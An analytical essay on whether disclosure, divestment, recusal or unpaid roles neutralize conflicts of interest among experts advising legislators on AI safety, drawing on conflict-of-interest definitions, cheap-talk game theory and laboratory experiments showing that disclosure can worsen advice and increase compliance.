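# Do disclosure and divestment neutralize conflicts of interest in AI safety advocacy?

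## What counts as a conflict of interest, and what the four remedies do

Someone has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as money, could distort a judgment they have a duty to make well. In AI policy, the term comes up mostly in discussions of expert advice. Legislators who want to regulate advanced AI rarely know enough to judge how dangerous the systems are or which safeguards would work, so they ask experts. Many of these experts work for AI companies, own shares in them, or depend on them for grants and contracts.

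An adviser who faces this objection usually chooses one of four remedies: disclosing the interest, selling it, stepping aside from the decision, or serving without pay. In 2024, for example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave up his stake in an AI safety startup. Whether any of these remedies neutralizes the conflict depends first on what the conflict is.

### The definition

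Many later policies borrow their definition of a conflict of interest from medicine. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, a US body that advises on health policy, published a report on the subject. Its second chapter, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, describes a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. The committee built on the work of the political theorist Dennis Thompson, whose 1993 definition, as quoted in *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden*, refers to judgment that "tends to be unduly influenced". The small change from a tendency to a risk makes it clearer that a conflict can exist even if no one's judgment has been distorted.

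The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve. For a doctor, it is the patient's welfare. For someone advising a legislature on AI, it is an accurate account of the risks and of what a proposed law would do about them. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition and favors to friends. Most of these are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

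So saying that an adviser has a conflict of interest describes the adviser's position and implies nothing about character. People still take offense, and the National Academies chapter answers two common replies. The first is "look at my record; I would never let money sway me." Outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. The second is "judge my advice, not my finances." People often seek advice because they cannot judge the matter themselves, and those who can judge the advice may do so only after the damage is done. The committee also disliked the phrase "perceived conflict of interest" because it suggests that a conflict is real only once someone has favored the wrong interest.

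The legal definition is similar. *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (Rodwin, 2018) traces the idea to the law of fiduciaries, people who hold power over another's affairs and owe that person loyalty. On Rodwin's reading of the law, a conflict exists when someone owes a duty to a party or a role and also has incentives or rival loyalties that encourage a breach of it. Both definitions require a duty. A company lobbyist who openly argues the company's case has an interest but hardly a conflict, since nobody expects impartial judgment from a lobbyist. The problem arises when someone with such an interest speaks as an expert or holds a public post, and the listener takes the advice as a disinterested reading of the evidence.

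Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. The Institute of Medicine's committee judged severity by how likely undue influence is (the size of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the adviser's discretion) and how much harm it could do (what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone holds the adviser to account). Conflicts in AI safety advice look serious by several of these criteria, even when the sums are modest. The field has few settled methods, so advisers have wide discretion. A statute affects everyone in its jurisdiction, and advisers who turn out to be wrong are rarely held to account.

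### How honest people end up biased

Some advisers with a conflict of interest know the right answer and give a different one, which is how people usually picture a conflict. Psychologists have put more effort into studying a less obvious process, motivated reasoning, in which people apply a laxer standard of evidence to conclusions they would like to reach. Dana describes it with a borrowed formula in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, an appendix to the 2009 report. People ask "Can I believe this?" when they welcome a claim and "Must I believe this?" when they don't.

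Dana relies on bargaining experiments from the 1990s. Subjects read the file of a real lawsuit, took the part of plaintiff or defendant, and bargained over real money that shrank the longer they took. Before bargaining, each secretly predicted what a neutral judge would award, and earned more for an accurate prediction. Plaintiffs still predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did. The further apart a pair's predictions were, the less likely the pair was to settle, which cost both of them money. When the experimenters assigned roles only after everyone had read the file, settlement rates rose markedly. Teaching subjects about the bias barely helped; they learned to see it in their opponents but not in themselves. Medical residents in a survey that Dana cites also saw less bias in themselves than in others. Of those surveyed, 61 percent said that drug promotions did not influence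 their own practice, but only 16 percent said the same of other physicians.

Conflicts of interest bias professionals too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five ambiguous cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but a line of text about a hypothetical client was enough to produce it.

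The second experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman matters more for the remedies. Members of the public played buyers, sellers and the agents of each in the sale of a company. The agents then gave the experimenter a private valuation, with a bonus for coming close to a panel of experts' figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents who earned a flat fee also favored their own side, and the pay scheme made no significant difference to private valuations. Having a side was therefore enough to shift an estimate, even with a bonus for accuracy. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but they were $4.2 million below the experts. With only 56 agents and a few dollars at stake, the null result on pay is weak evidence of how a large shareholding affects someone.

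How far this goes seems to depend on when people learn of the incentive and whether they can justify the biased view. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client for a commission that depended on the choice. Advisers who knew about the commission before they studied the investments gave biased advice more often than those who learned of it after privately making up their minds. The bias persisted when advisers had even a very weak justification, but disappeared when the experimenters removed every justification. People can find many justifications for either worry or calm about future AI risk. The timing result is a particular problem for divestment, because a view that someone formed while holding shares may well persist after they sell them.

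### The interests around AI safety advice

Equity is the clearest case, because advice that becomes law can change what a company is worth. *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations and industry* (2016) rates shares and share options in a drug company as a great risk, since a good trial result can benefit the holder directly. A clause in an AI bill could also benefit a shareholder in a large developer, or the founder of a small firm that sells safety tests. Unvested equity, which employees receive only if they stay for a set period, usually cannot be sold and gives them an added reason to keep their employer happy. A salary gives them that reason too, but it does not rise with the company's value.

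Grants can create conflicts of interest indirectly. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, back organizations that warn about the harms of AI. Such a group may own no shares but still depend on its donors to renew their grants.

Contracts for testing and auditing are another source of conflicts. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, a Massachusetts Senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Someone who runs an evaluation firm and recommends such a rule is asking the state to create customers for the firm. The developer would also be paying its own examiner, as companies do with their auditors. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case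 of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) attributes the failures of company auditing partly to "moral seduction", in which auditors often do not notice how compromised they have become. Evaluators also need access to models, sometimes before release, and a developer that grants access can withdraw it. The prospect of future jobs similarly influences researchers and legislative staff, because there are few frontier employers.

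The last group, nonfinancial interests, covers stakes other than money, such as a career, a reputation, a published position or a cause. Someone who has argued for ten years that AI could end humanity, or that such talk is hype, has a real stake in not changing sides. The 2009 committee counted professional advancement and recognition as secondary interests. It explained that policies concentrate on money because money is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, not because it is necessarily more corrupting. Rodwin objects to extending the concept of a conflict of interest to opinions and intellectual commitments.

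Financial interests in AI can push advice towards alarm as well as reassurance, so the direction of bias is harder to guess than with a drug company's shareholder. A developer facing costly rules and its investors gain if legislators relax. Yet ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the heads of both companies calling their own best models dangerous and asking for regulation in the run-up to stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies appeared to want public favor and the chance to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the warnings coincide with competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional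 Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the labs' finances, including their high rate of spending, could be the real reason for a slowdown.

Anthropic replies that it has been calling for regulation for several years. All three articles infer a motive from circumstances that would be the same if the warnings were true. A legislator who learns that an adviser owns AI shares still does not know in which direction to correct the advice.

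### How the advice reaches legislators

Committee testimony is the most visible route of influence, because witnesses give their names and affiliations, speak on the record, and can be questioned about money. Published reports are also public, but they may name the funder only in small print, and legislators may learn of the conclusions second-hand, from a newspaper or an aide. Private briefings leave little trace. Seconded staff are experts who work in a legislative office while an outside organization pays them. They shape decisions from inside the office, and their colleagues may stop thinking of them as outsiders.

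An adviser who drafts a bill can stay hidden, because statutory text carries no byline. In October 2026 a draft federal AI safety bill by Anthropic leaked to the press. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by the company's head of federal affairs, who said that Anthropic had shared the text with "a small number of congressional offices" after policymakers asked what its proposals would look like as a bill. Among other objections, Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote that the government would probably rely on an evaluator picked by a lab to see inside that lab. Outsiders could raise this objection only because the draft had leaked.

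### What each remedy changes

Disclosure means telling the recipient or the public about an interest while keeping it. The incentive remains, so any benefit has to come from what other people do with the information or from the adviser's discomfort at having to reveal it. Rodwin explains that in fiduciary law, the informed client can end the relationship, insist that the adviser drop the conflicting activity, or take other precautions, and a court can supervise. A legislator can seek a second opinion, but often from someone with a similar stake. The information may also be incomplete. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (2011) cites examples from tobacco litigation of declarations that told only part of the truth. McCartney (2025), in *Conflicts of interest in healthcare*, concludes that transparency is better seen as one necessary step within a larger system.

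Divestment means selling or giving away some or all of a financial interest, which reduces or removes the financial incentive. It applies only to interests the adviser can transfer, such as shares. An adviser who divests still has the same career, colleagues and published positions, and may still hope for a job.

An adviser who recuses keeps the interest but takes no part in any discussion or decision that involves it. This protects the decision if the adviser also stays out of informal conversations, but the decision-maker loses the adviser's knowledge. McCartney calls conflicts a "wicked problem" because the people who have them are often the ones who know most. A committee member can recuse by leaving the room for one item, but an outside expert whose whole contribution is advice on AI law would have to stop advising altogether.

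An unpaid role is a position with no salary or equity, or with only token pay. It removes the reward for that position but doesn't change what the adviser owns or earns elsewhere. The flat-fee agents still leaned towards their own side, which is a reason to expect unpaid roles to have limited effects.

### Three questions, and the evidence for answering them

The 2009 committee said that conflict-of-interest policies have two purposes: protecting the integrity of professional judgment and sustaining public confidence in it. It added that people who rely on professionals must have good reason to trust them. For advice, this gives three separate tests of a remedy: whether it makes the advice less biased, whether it helps the recipient weigh the advice despite any bias that remains, and whether it produces warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the advice is.

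A remedy can change how much legislators trust an adviser without changing how reliable her advice is. Suppose an adviser sells her shares but keeps giving the same slanted advice, because she came to believe it while she owned them. If legislators now trust her more, the sale has raised their trust without improving her advice. If a careful adviser discloses a small grant and legislators then ignore her, they trust her too little. That is also a failure, though a rule aimed only at suspicion would not count it as one.

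No single kind of evidence covers all three tests. Economic theory can show what follows if advisers and recipients respond to incentives in a specified way, but not whether they do. Laboratory experiments come closest to measuring bias, because the experimenter knows the right answer and assigns the conflict at random, but the stakes are tiny and the advisers are usually strangers to the people they advise. Trials with real doctors and patients are more realistic, yet they often record trust or choices without establishing whether the advice was good. Changes in the law show how whole professions behave when money is at stake, although other things change in the same years. Committee records let researchers compare the votes of conflicted and unconflicted members, but companies may seek out experts who already agree with them, so the money may not be the cause of a difference in votes. Cases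 from AI policy show how advisers and their critics use the four remedies, but there are few such cases, and for most of them nobody can yet say what unbiased advice would have been.

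## What theory predicts when an adviser's interest is known

If a legislator knows an adviser's bias, he can try to correct for it. This works when the bias is sincere. If an adviser believes her estimates but they are always 0.1 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, he can subtract 0.1 to get her unbiased estimate. But an adviser who expects the correction can raise her estimate to offset it, and the legislator then has to guess by how much. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) works out how much he can still learn. In its model, both sides know the size and direction of the bias from the start, and each knows that the other knows, so anything the legislator fails to learn is lost despite full disclosure.

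### How much a biased adviser can convey

The adviser learns the truth and sends a message, and the recipient then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the message has no direct effect on either party's payoff and nobody can check it. The adviser cannot commit to being honest, and the recipient cannot commit to following her advice.

Wolitzky (2024) sets out the standard case in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Let θ be the right strictness for a safety rule, with every value from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest possible) equally likely. The legislator chooses a strictness a and loses (a − θ)², so he wants a to equal θ. The adviser, who might run a firm that sells safety tests, loses (a − θ − b)², so she wants a rule that is stricter than the right one by b.

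If b = 0.1 and the legislator believed every number he heard, an adviser who saw 0.4 would say 0.5 and get exactly the rule she wanted. Knowing this, he would subtract 0.1. She would then say 0.6, he would subtract 0.2, and so on. Inflating advice because one expects the recipient to discount it is called strategic exaggeration, and here it makes exact numbers uninformative.

Vague messages are more credible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high". The legislator takes "low" to mean somewhere between 0 and 0.3 and picks the midpoint, 0.15. He takes "high" to mean 0.3 to 1 and picks 0.65. An adviser who sees 0.2 wants a rule of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "low". Her only way to exaggerate is to say "high", and that would push the rule too far above what she wants. The cut falls at 0.3 because an adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway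 between the two rules, so she doesn't care which message she sends.

In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the range splits into intervals, and the adviser reveals only which interval contains the truth. When the truth lies at a cut between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between reporting either one. In the standard case, this makes each interval 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.1, the widths are 0.3 and 0.7, and a third interval doesn't fit. With b = 0.05, three intervals fit, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. When b is 0.25 or more, only one interval fits, so the adviser can convey nothing.

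The legislator's expected loss is the variance that remains after he hears the message. An interval of width w contributes w³/12, so for b = 0.1 the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Cuts | Variance left | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 63% |
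| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 | 81% |

These figures are for the most informative equilibrium. There is always another in which the legislator ignores the adviser and she has no reason to say anything meaningful. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* found that senders in laboratory experiments passed on less information as interests diverged, but still somewhat more than the model predicts.

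The bias makes the legislator's decisions less precise but doesn't shift them on average, since he draws the right inference from each message. The lost precision hurts the adviser too. Her expected loss is his plus b², or 0.041 when b = 0.1, but it would be only 0.01 if she could bind herself to tell the truth. The legislator would also do better to let her write the rule. It would always be 0.1 too strict, but his expected loss would fall from 0.031 to 0.01. However, he can't credibly promise to leave her number alone, because once he has it he will want to correct it.

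The model assumes that the recipient always draws the right inference and therefore trusts the adviser exactly as much as she deserves, so it cannot be used to test whether that trust is warranted.

### What partial divestment would buy

Suppose the adviser cares about getting the rule right but also earns money in proportion to its strictness, at a rate that depends on how many shares she owns. Her preferred rule then exceeds the right one by an amount b proportional to her shareholding, so selling half the shares halves b. On this account, a partial sale helps least when the stake is largest. Cutting b from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the remaining variance, from 0.031 to 0.016, but cutting it from 0.5 to 0.25 achieves nothing, because she cannot convey any information at either level.

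Shares are rarely the only source of bias. If half of a bias of 0.1 comes from shares and half from a career spent arguing for strict rules, selling all the shares only reduces it to 0.05. The legislator must also know about the sale. Otherwise he keeps discounting for the old bias and doesn't benefit from a more precise message.

The same numbers give a rough test for recusal. Replacing a conflicted expert with a less informed, unconflicted one helps only if the replacement's ignorance leaves less variance than the expert's bias did. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only when the bias grows further.

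Real disclosure gives a legislator much less information than Crawford and Sobel assume. A declaration of interests may list a company and perhaps the value of a holding, but it leaves out what the legislator needs to know, which is how much stricter or laxer a rule the holder wants because of that interest. Crawford and Sobel also assume that the adviser knows the truth, but nobody knows how strict a rule on advanced AI should be.

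### Narrower questions and second opinions

A legislator can sometimes learn more from a conflicted adviser by asking a different question. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants to make a sale but doesn't care which good she sells, so she has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both gain. Similarly, someone who profits from any mandatory safety test could still say honestly which of two tests works better, as long as she doesn't sell one of them. Wolitzky questions how robust the model's result is, because even a slight private preference between the goods could determine what the seller says.

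Honesty is also easier when the truth can take only a few values. If the right strictness had to be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, an adviser with b = 0.1 would report it exactly, because even the smallest lie would leave the rule further from the one she wants than the truth would. But if the right strictness can take any value, limiting her to a few possible answers does not remove the temptation to lie when the truth is near the boundary between two of them.

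A second adviser can help even if she is also biased. In the simplest model, both advisers know the truth, and the legislator responds to any disagreement with a decision both dislike, so neither can gain by lying if the other tells the truth. But AI experts honestly disagree about the risks, so a legislator who punished disagreement would often punish honest advisers.

### Silence as bad news

In cheap talk an adviser can say anything. The other standard approach assumes people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If he says "at least six", they conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and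 charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number. Economists call this process unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about salesmen, because buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavorable.

Financial interests seem well suited to voluntary disclosure, since an adviser can often document what she owns. Advisers with no AI shares would say so. Among the rest, those with the smallest holdings would gain by disclosing the amount, and so on until only those with the largest holdings stayed silent and legislators assumed the worst of them. A law against lying would then make a duty to disclose unnecessary.

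An adviser will disclose everything only if the recipient notices silence, can check what the adviser does say, and is sure the adviser has something to reveal. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) show that full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium when the recipient is unsure what the adviser knows. An expert who says nothing about whether a model could help someone build a weapon may be hiding a result, or may never have run the test.

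*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) finds that mandatory disclosure hurts the recipient of advice when the expert's bias is small. In the paper's model, a recipient who knows which way the expert leans infers more from her silence. If he knows that she profits from strict rules, he takes her silence about a danger to mean that the danger is small, even when she is silent because she doesn't know.

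### When nobody knows which way the adviser leans

Mandatory disclosure can also hurt when advisers are fully informed. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared cheap talk in which the adviser had to disclose any bias with cheap talk in which the recipient had to infer it. In many of their settings, both parties were better off without disclosure, notably when different advisers could be biased in opposite directions.

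A variation on the standard case shows how disclosing the direction of an adviser's lean can make her advice less informative. Suppose the legislator knows that an adviser leans by 0.1 but thinks she is equally likely to lean up or down. She again says "low" or "high". He has no reason to adjust for a lean in either direction, so he picks 0.26 when she says "low" and 0.74 when she says "high". An adviser who leans up says "high" whenever the truth is above 0.4, and one who leans down says it only when the truth is above 0.6. The variance left after her message is 0.026. If she had to disclose her direction, the cutoff would move to 0.3 for an upward lean or 0.7 for a downward one. One message would then cover most of the range, and the remaining variance would be 0.031. With a lean of 0.3, disclosure would end communication altogether and leave a variance of 0.083, compared with 0.058 if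 her direction stayed secret.

AI policy has this kind of uncertainty, because industry money can push advisers either way. But the benefit of secrecy depends on the legislator knowing how likely each direction is. A legislator who assumes that all company money favors lax rules will adjust for some advisers' bias in the wrong direction, whether they disclose or not. And when an adviser declares her AI shares, the direction of her bias may remain as unclear as before. In that case, disclosure doesn't do the harm that Li and Madarász describe, but it doesn't do much good either.

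### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

Suspicion can distort the advice of unbiased people. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Morris models an adviser who may be "good", sharing the decision maker's aims, or "bad", always pushing in one known direction. She gets evidence that is informative but sometimes wrong, and she gives advice twice. After the first decision everyone learns the truth, and the decision maker revises his opinion of her before she advises him again.

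Suppose the legislator thinks an adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased toward strict rules. The evidence points to the right rule three times in four. An honest adviser reports it accurately, while a biased one always recommends a strict rule. If the adviser recommends a lax rule, the legislator concludes that she is honest. If she recommends a strict rule and turns out to be wrong, his confidence in her honesty falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. If she turns out to be right, it still falls, to 43 percent, because a biased adviser was certain to recommend a strict rule and an honest one was not.

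An honest adviser who wants her future advice to count therefore has a reason to recommend a lax rule against her own evidence, even if she does not value her reputation for its own sake. Morris shows that if the later decision matters enough compared with the present one, the first round of advice conveys nothing. Every adviser makes the same recommendation to protect her reputation, so the listener cannot learn from it what the evidence is or whether she is honest.

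Concern for reputation also has benefits. Biased advisers may moderate what they say, and the decision maker learns something about whether the adviser is biased. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice.

His result depends on everyone eventually learning the truth, which may never happen with AI. If a legislature passes a strict rule and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the rule prevented one. In the example above, confidence in anyone who recommended a strict rule would then settle at 33 percent. If the truth came out, confidence would average 37 percent for an honest adviser with evidence for the rule and 26 percent for a biased adviser with evidence against it. So when the truth stays hidden, recommending the rule hurts the honest adviser's reputation more and the biased adviser's less.

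Morris also assumes that everyone knows which way a biased adviser would lean. If the bias could go either way and advisers choose between only two messages, honest advisers can tell the truth. With a wider range of messages, honest advisers cluster in the middle because both extremes look suspect. An AI expert who fears being taken for either an alarmist or an industry apologist has a similar reason to give a moderate view that she doesn't hold.

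### Advice against the adviser's own leaning

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a rational decision maker may benefit from seeking biased advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied his argument to foreign policy. When an adviser recommends against their known leaning, the surprise can alert a leader to dangers in a way that neutral advice cannot.

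In a hypothetical example, a legislator thinks a proposed AI rule is equally likely to be worthwhile or useless. A neutral adviser endorses 80 percent of worthwhile rules and 20 percent of useless ones, so her endorsement raises his confidence that the rule is worthwhile to 80 percent. An adviser who dislikes regulation endorses only 40 percent of worthwhile rules and 2 percent of useless ones. Her endorsement raises his confidence to 95 percent, but her opposition lowers it only to 38 percent. If he will vote for the rule only when he is 90 percent sure it is worthwhile, only an endorsement from the adviser who dislikes regulation would change his vote.

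This adviser applies a slanted standard but doesn't choose her words based on how the recipient will react. Strategic advisers, who do, show a similar pattern. When b = 0.05 in the standard case, the lowest message of an adviser who wants strict rules places the truth within a band 0.133 wide, while her highest covers more than half the range. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarizes a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken in which the recipient doesn't know whether the adviser is biased. In that model, an unbiased adviser can reveal the truth exactly only when it is low enough.

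Legislators can take an adviser's interest into account only if they know what it is. When the head of an AI company asks for regulation, the request deserves no extra weight if the company stands to gain from the rules, even though it sounds like a persuasive admission against interest.

### Costly signals

Advisers who can't prove their good faith with words may try to prove it by giving something up. The theory goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, which *Signaling Games* (2007) lists as the earliest work on signaling games. In Spence's model, employers can't observe ability, but able people find schooling less of a burden. Employers can then identify them by their degrees, even if the schooling teaches nothing, as long as the burden is too great for a degree to be worth getting for everyone else. In general, sending the signal must be worthwhile for people who have the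 hidden quality and not for those who lack it.

Divestment can meet this requirement when the bias is purely financial. An adviser who promotes a rule to raise the value of her shares gains nothing by giving them away to be believed. An honest adviser may accept the loss because she cares about the rule. Divestment also avoids the problem that Morris describes. As more people make a false statement and listeners stop reacting to it, each speaker gives up less by making it, but an adviser who divests loses the same amount of money however many others do so.

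The signal is weaker if the sacrifice is small or hard to see. An adviser who sells shares at the market price gives up only the gains she expected beyond that price. She may even think the shares are overpriced, in which case selling them is no sacrifice. Giving shares away, or forfeiting unvested equity, costs more and is easier for outsiders to interpret. Even a large sacrifice can mislead them if the adviser has another motive. An adviser who is devoted to a cause or expects a good job later may give up a lot of money to be believed. Her sacrifice then shows that she was not after that money, but not whether her estimate of the risk is sound.

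Penalties for false advice would address accuracy more directly. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) adds to the Crawford and Sobel model a second channel on which misreporting is penalized. As the penalty shrinks, the outcome approaches that of ordinary cheap talk, so a token penalty would change little. Grossman considers warranties against breakdown for sellers who can't prove quality. Both approaches require someone to be able to establish later that the advice was false or the product failed. An adviser could stake money on what AI systems will do next year, but could hardly do so on whether a law will prevent a catastrophe, because it would be hard to establish afterward that the law had made the difference.

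## Laboratory experiments on disclosing a conflict

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the recipient knows how biased the adviser is and corrects for it as well as possible. Real recipients may correct too little or too much. Disclosure could also strengthen or weaken any scruples advisers have about misleading people. Laboratory experiments can test both possibilities by randomly choosing which advisers must disclose a conflict.

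### Coin jars and house prices

Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the best-known of these experiments, which he published with George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005. The participants, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students, played either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess, but saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from three feet away. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, sent the estimators a suggested value.

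Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, so they had no conflict. Others earned up to $5.50 when the guess was too high. For about half of this second group, a note in large type under the adviser's suggestion disclosed the incentive to the estimator. All the advisers also privately wrote down their own best estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the experimenters could compare what advisers said with what they believed.

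Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, on average. When the conflict was disclosed, the gap was $7.10. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, while the average distance between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. The estimators' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. They also earned less and their advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

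One drawback of using jars of coins was that people tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice could accidentally bring an estimator closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess almost exactly matched the jars' average value, even though individual guesses were further off than without it.

The next experiment avoided this problem by using four houses near the university, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers, but not estimators, saw the tax valuation and the prices of comparable houses. The 261 participants stayed in the same pairs for four rounds, so an adviser could lose an estimator's trust. Advisers who had to disclose their conflict wrote the statement out by hand. Disclosure again made the advice worse, and this time it clearly cost the estimators money.

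| Experiment and condition | Adviser's private estimate | Advice | Estimator's guess | Estimator's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jars (average value $18.16), no conflict | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 |
| Jars, hidden conflict | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 |
| Jars, disclosed conflict | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 |
| Houses (average price $190,384), no conflict | about $202,000 | about $204,500 | about $203,000 | $1.86 |
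| Houses, hidden conflict | $203,205 | $236,138 | $221,209 | $1.37 |
| Houses, disclosed conflict | $203,939 | $255,394 | $229,605 | $0.87 |

The average guess for the houses rose by about $8,000, which was not statistically significant. The estimators lost more than a third of their earnings, a statistically significant drop, because their guesses were more scattered as well as higher.

### Why disclosure backfired

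One explanation for the worse advice is that advisers strategically exaggerate to offset the discount they expect recipients to apply. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel freer to give biased advice because the recipient has been warned.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that strategic exaggeration makes little sense for an adviser with no scruples. If a higher figure would earn her more, she should have given it even when the conflict was hidden. So the advisers with hidden conflicts must have been holding back, perhaps out of conscience or a fear of losing credibility.

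In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested strategic exaggeration and moral licensing separately. Many of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts. A smaller group toned it down because they expected recipients to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. In another of their studies, participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first. This supports moral licensing, although stated ethical judgments are weaker evidence than behavior.

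Disclosure would do no harm if recipients discounted the advice enough to offset the extra bias. They don't, probably because of anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. Cain cites a mock trial in which a plaintiff asked some jurors for $15 million to $50 million and others for $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, although the judge had told the jurors that such requests were not evidence.

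Cain and Moore also ran an unpublished experiment on whether warnings weaken anchoring. They asked 112 students to estimate facts such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50 percent too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others learned that it was random, or read a vague notice that its source "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another". The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. A declaration that only names an AI company resembles the vague notice.

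### Following advice that one distrusts

Estimators in these games never met their advisers. When people do meet their adviser, disclosure of a conflict can make them feel more pressure to follow the advice, even while they trust it less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported this effect in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), based on six experiments.

In the first experiment, members of the public in Pittsburgh chose between two dice, each with its own list of small prizes. In a pilot test, 98 percent preferred die A. A stranger recommended one of the dice, handed over both lists of prizes, and watched the participant choose. Advisers with a conflict could roll for a prize only if the participant picked die B, and most recommended die B. Of the participants they advised to pick die B, 53 percent did so when the conflict was hidden and 81 percent when the adviser disclosed it.

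Participants could see both lists, so they were hardly deferring to superior knowledge. After a disclosure, they trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable saying no. Sah and colleagues call this the "panhandler effect", in which a statement meant as a warning comes across as a request for a favor.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe a second source of pressure, "insinuation anxiety", which is the worry that turning down an adviser who has just disclosed a conflict may look like an accusation of corruption. They asked people to imagine being patients and played them a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. When the doctor mentioned a financial interest in the treatment, the listeners trusted him less but said they would find it harder to refuse.

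The later dice experiments varied the stakes, who disclosed the conflict, and whether people chose in private. The table gives the percentage of people who took the worse die after their adviser recommended it.

| Variation | Conflict hidden | Adviser disclosed it | Third party disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 53 | 81 | |
| Larger prizes, up to $50 | 36 | 82 | |
| Adviser knew more about the prizes | 64 | 87 | |
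| Third party disclosed without telling the adviser | | 84 | 52 |
| Same, repeated | | 92 | 47 |
| Third party disclosed and the adviser knew | | 92 | 72 |
| Choice made after the adviser left | 15 | 59 | |
| Choice made in front of the adviser | 28 | 88 | |
| Final choice after a chance to reconsider alone | 28 | 50 | |

Disclosure by a third party worked better than disclosure by the adviser, especially when the adviser didn't know about the third party's disclosure. People trusted the advice about equally little either way, so the difference came from social pressure. Letting people reconsider after the adviser left also helped. Of those who had taken the worse die in front of an adviser who had disclosed, 43 percent switched.

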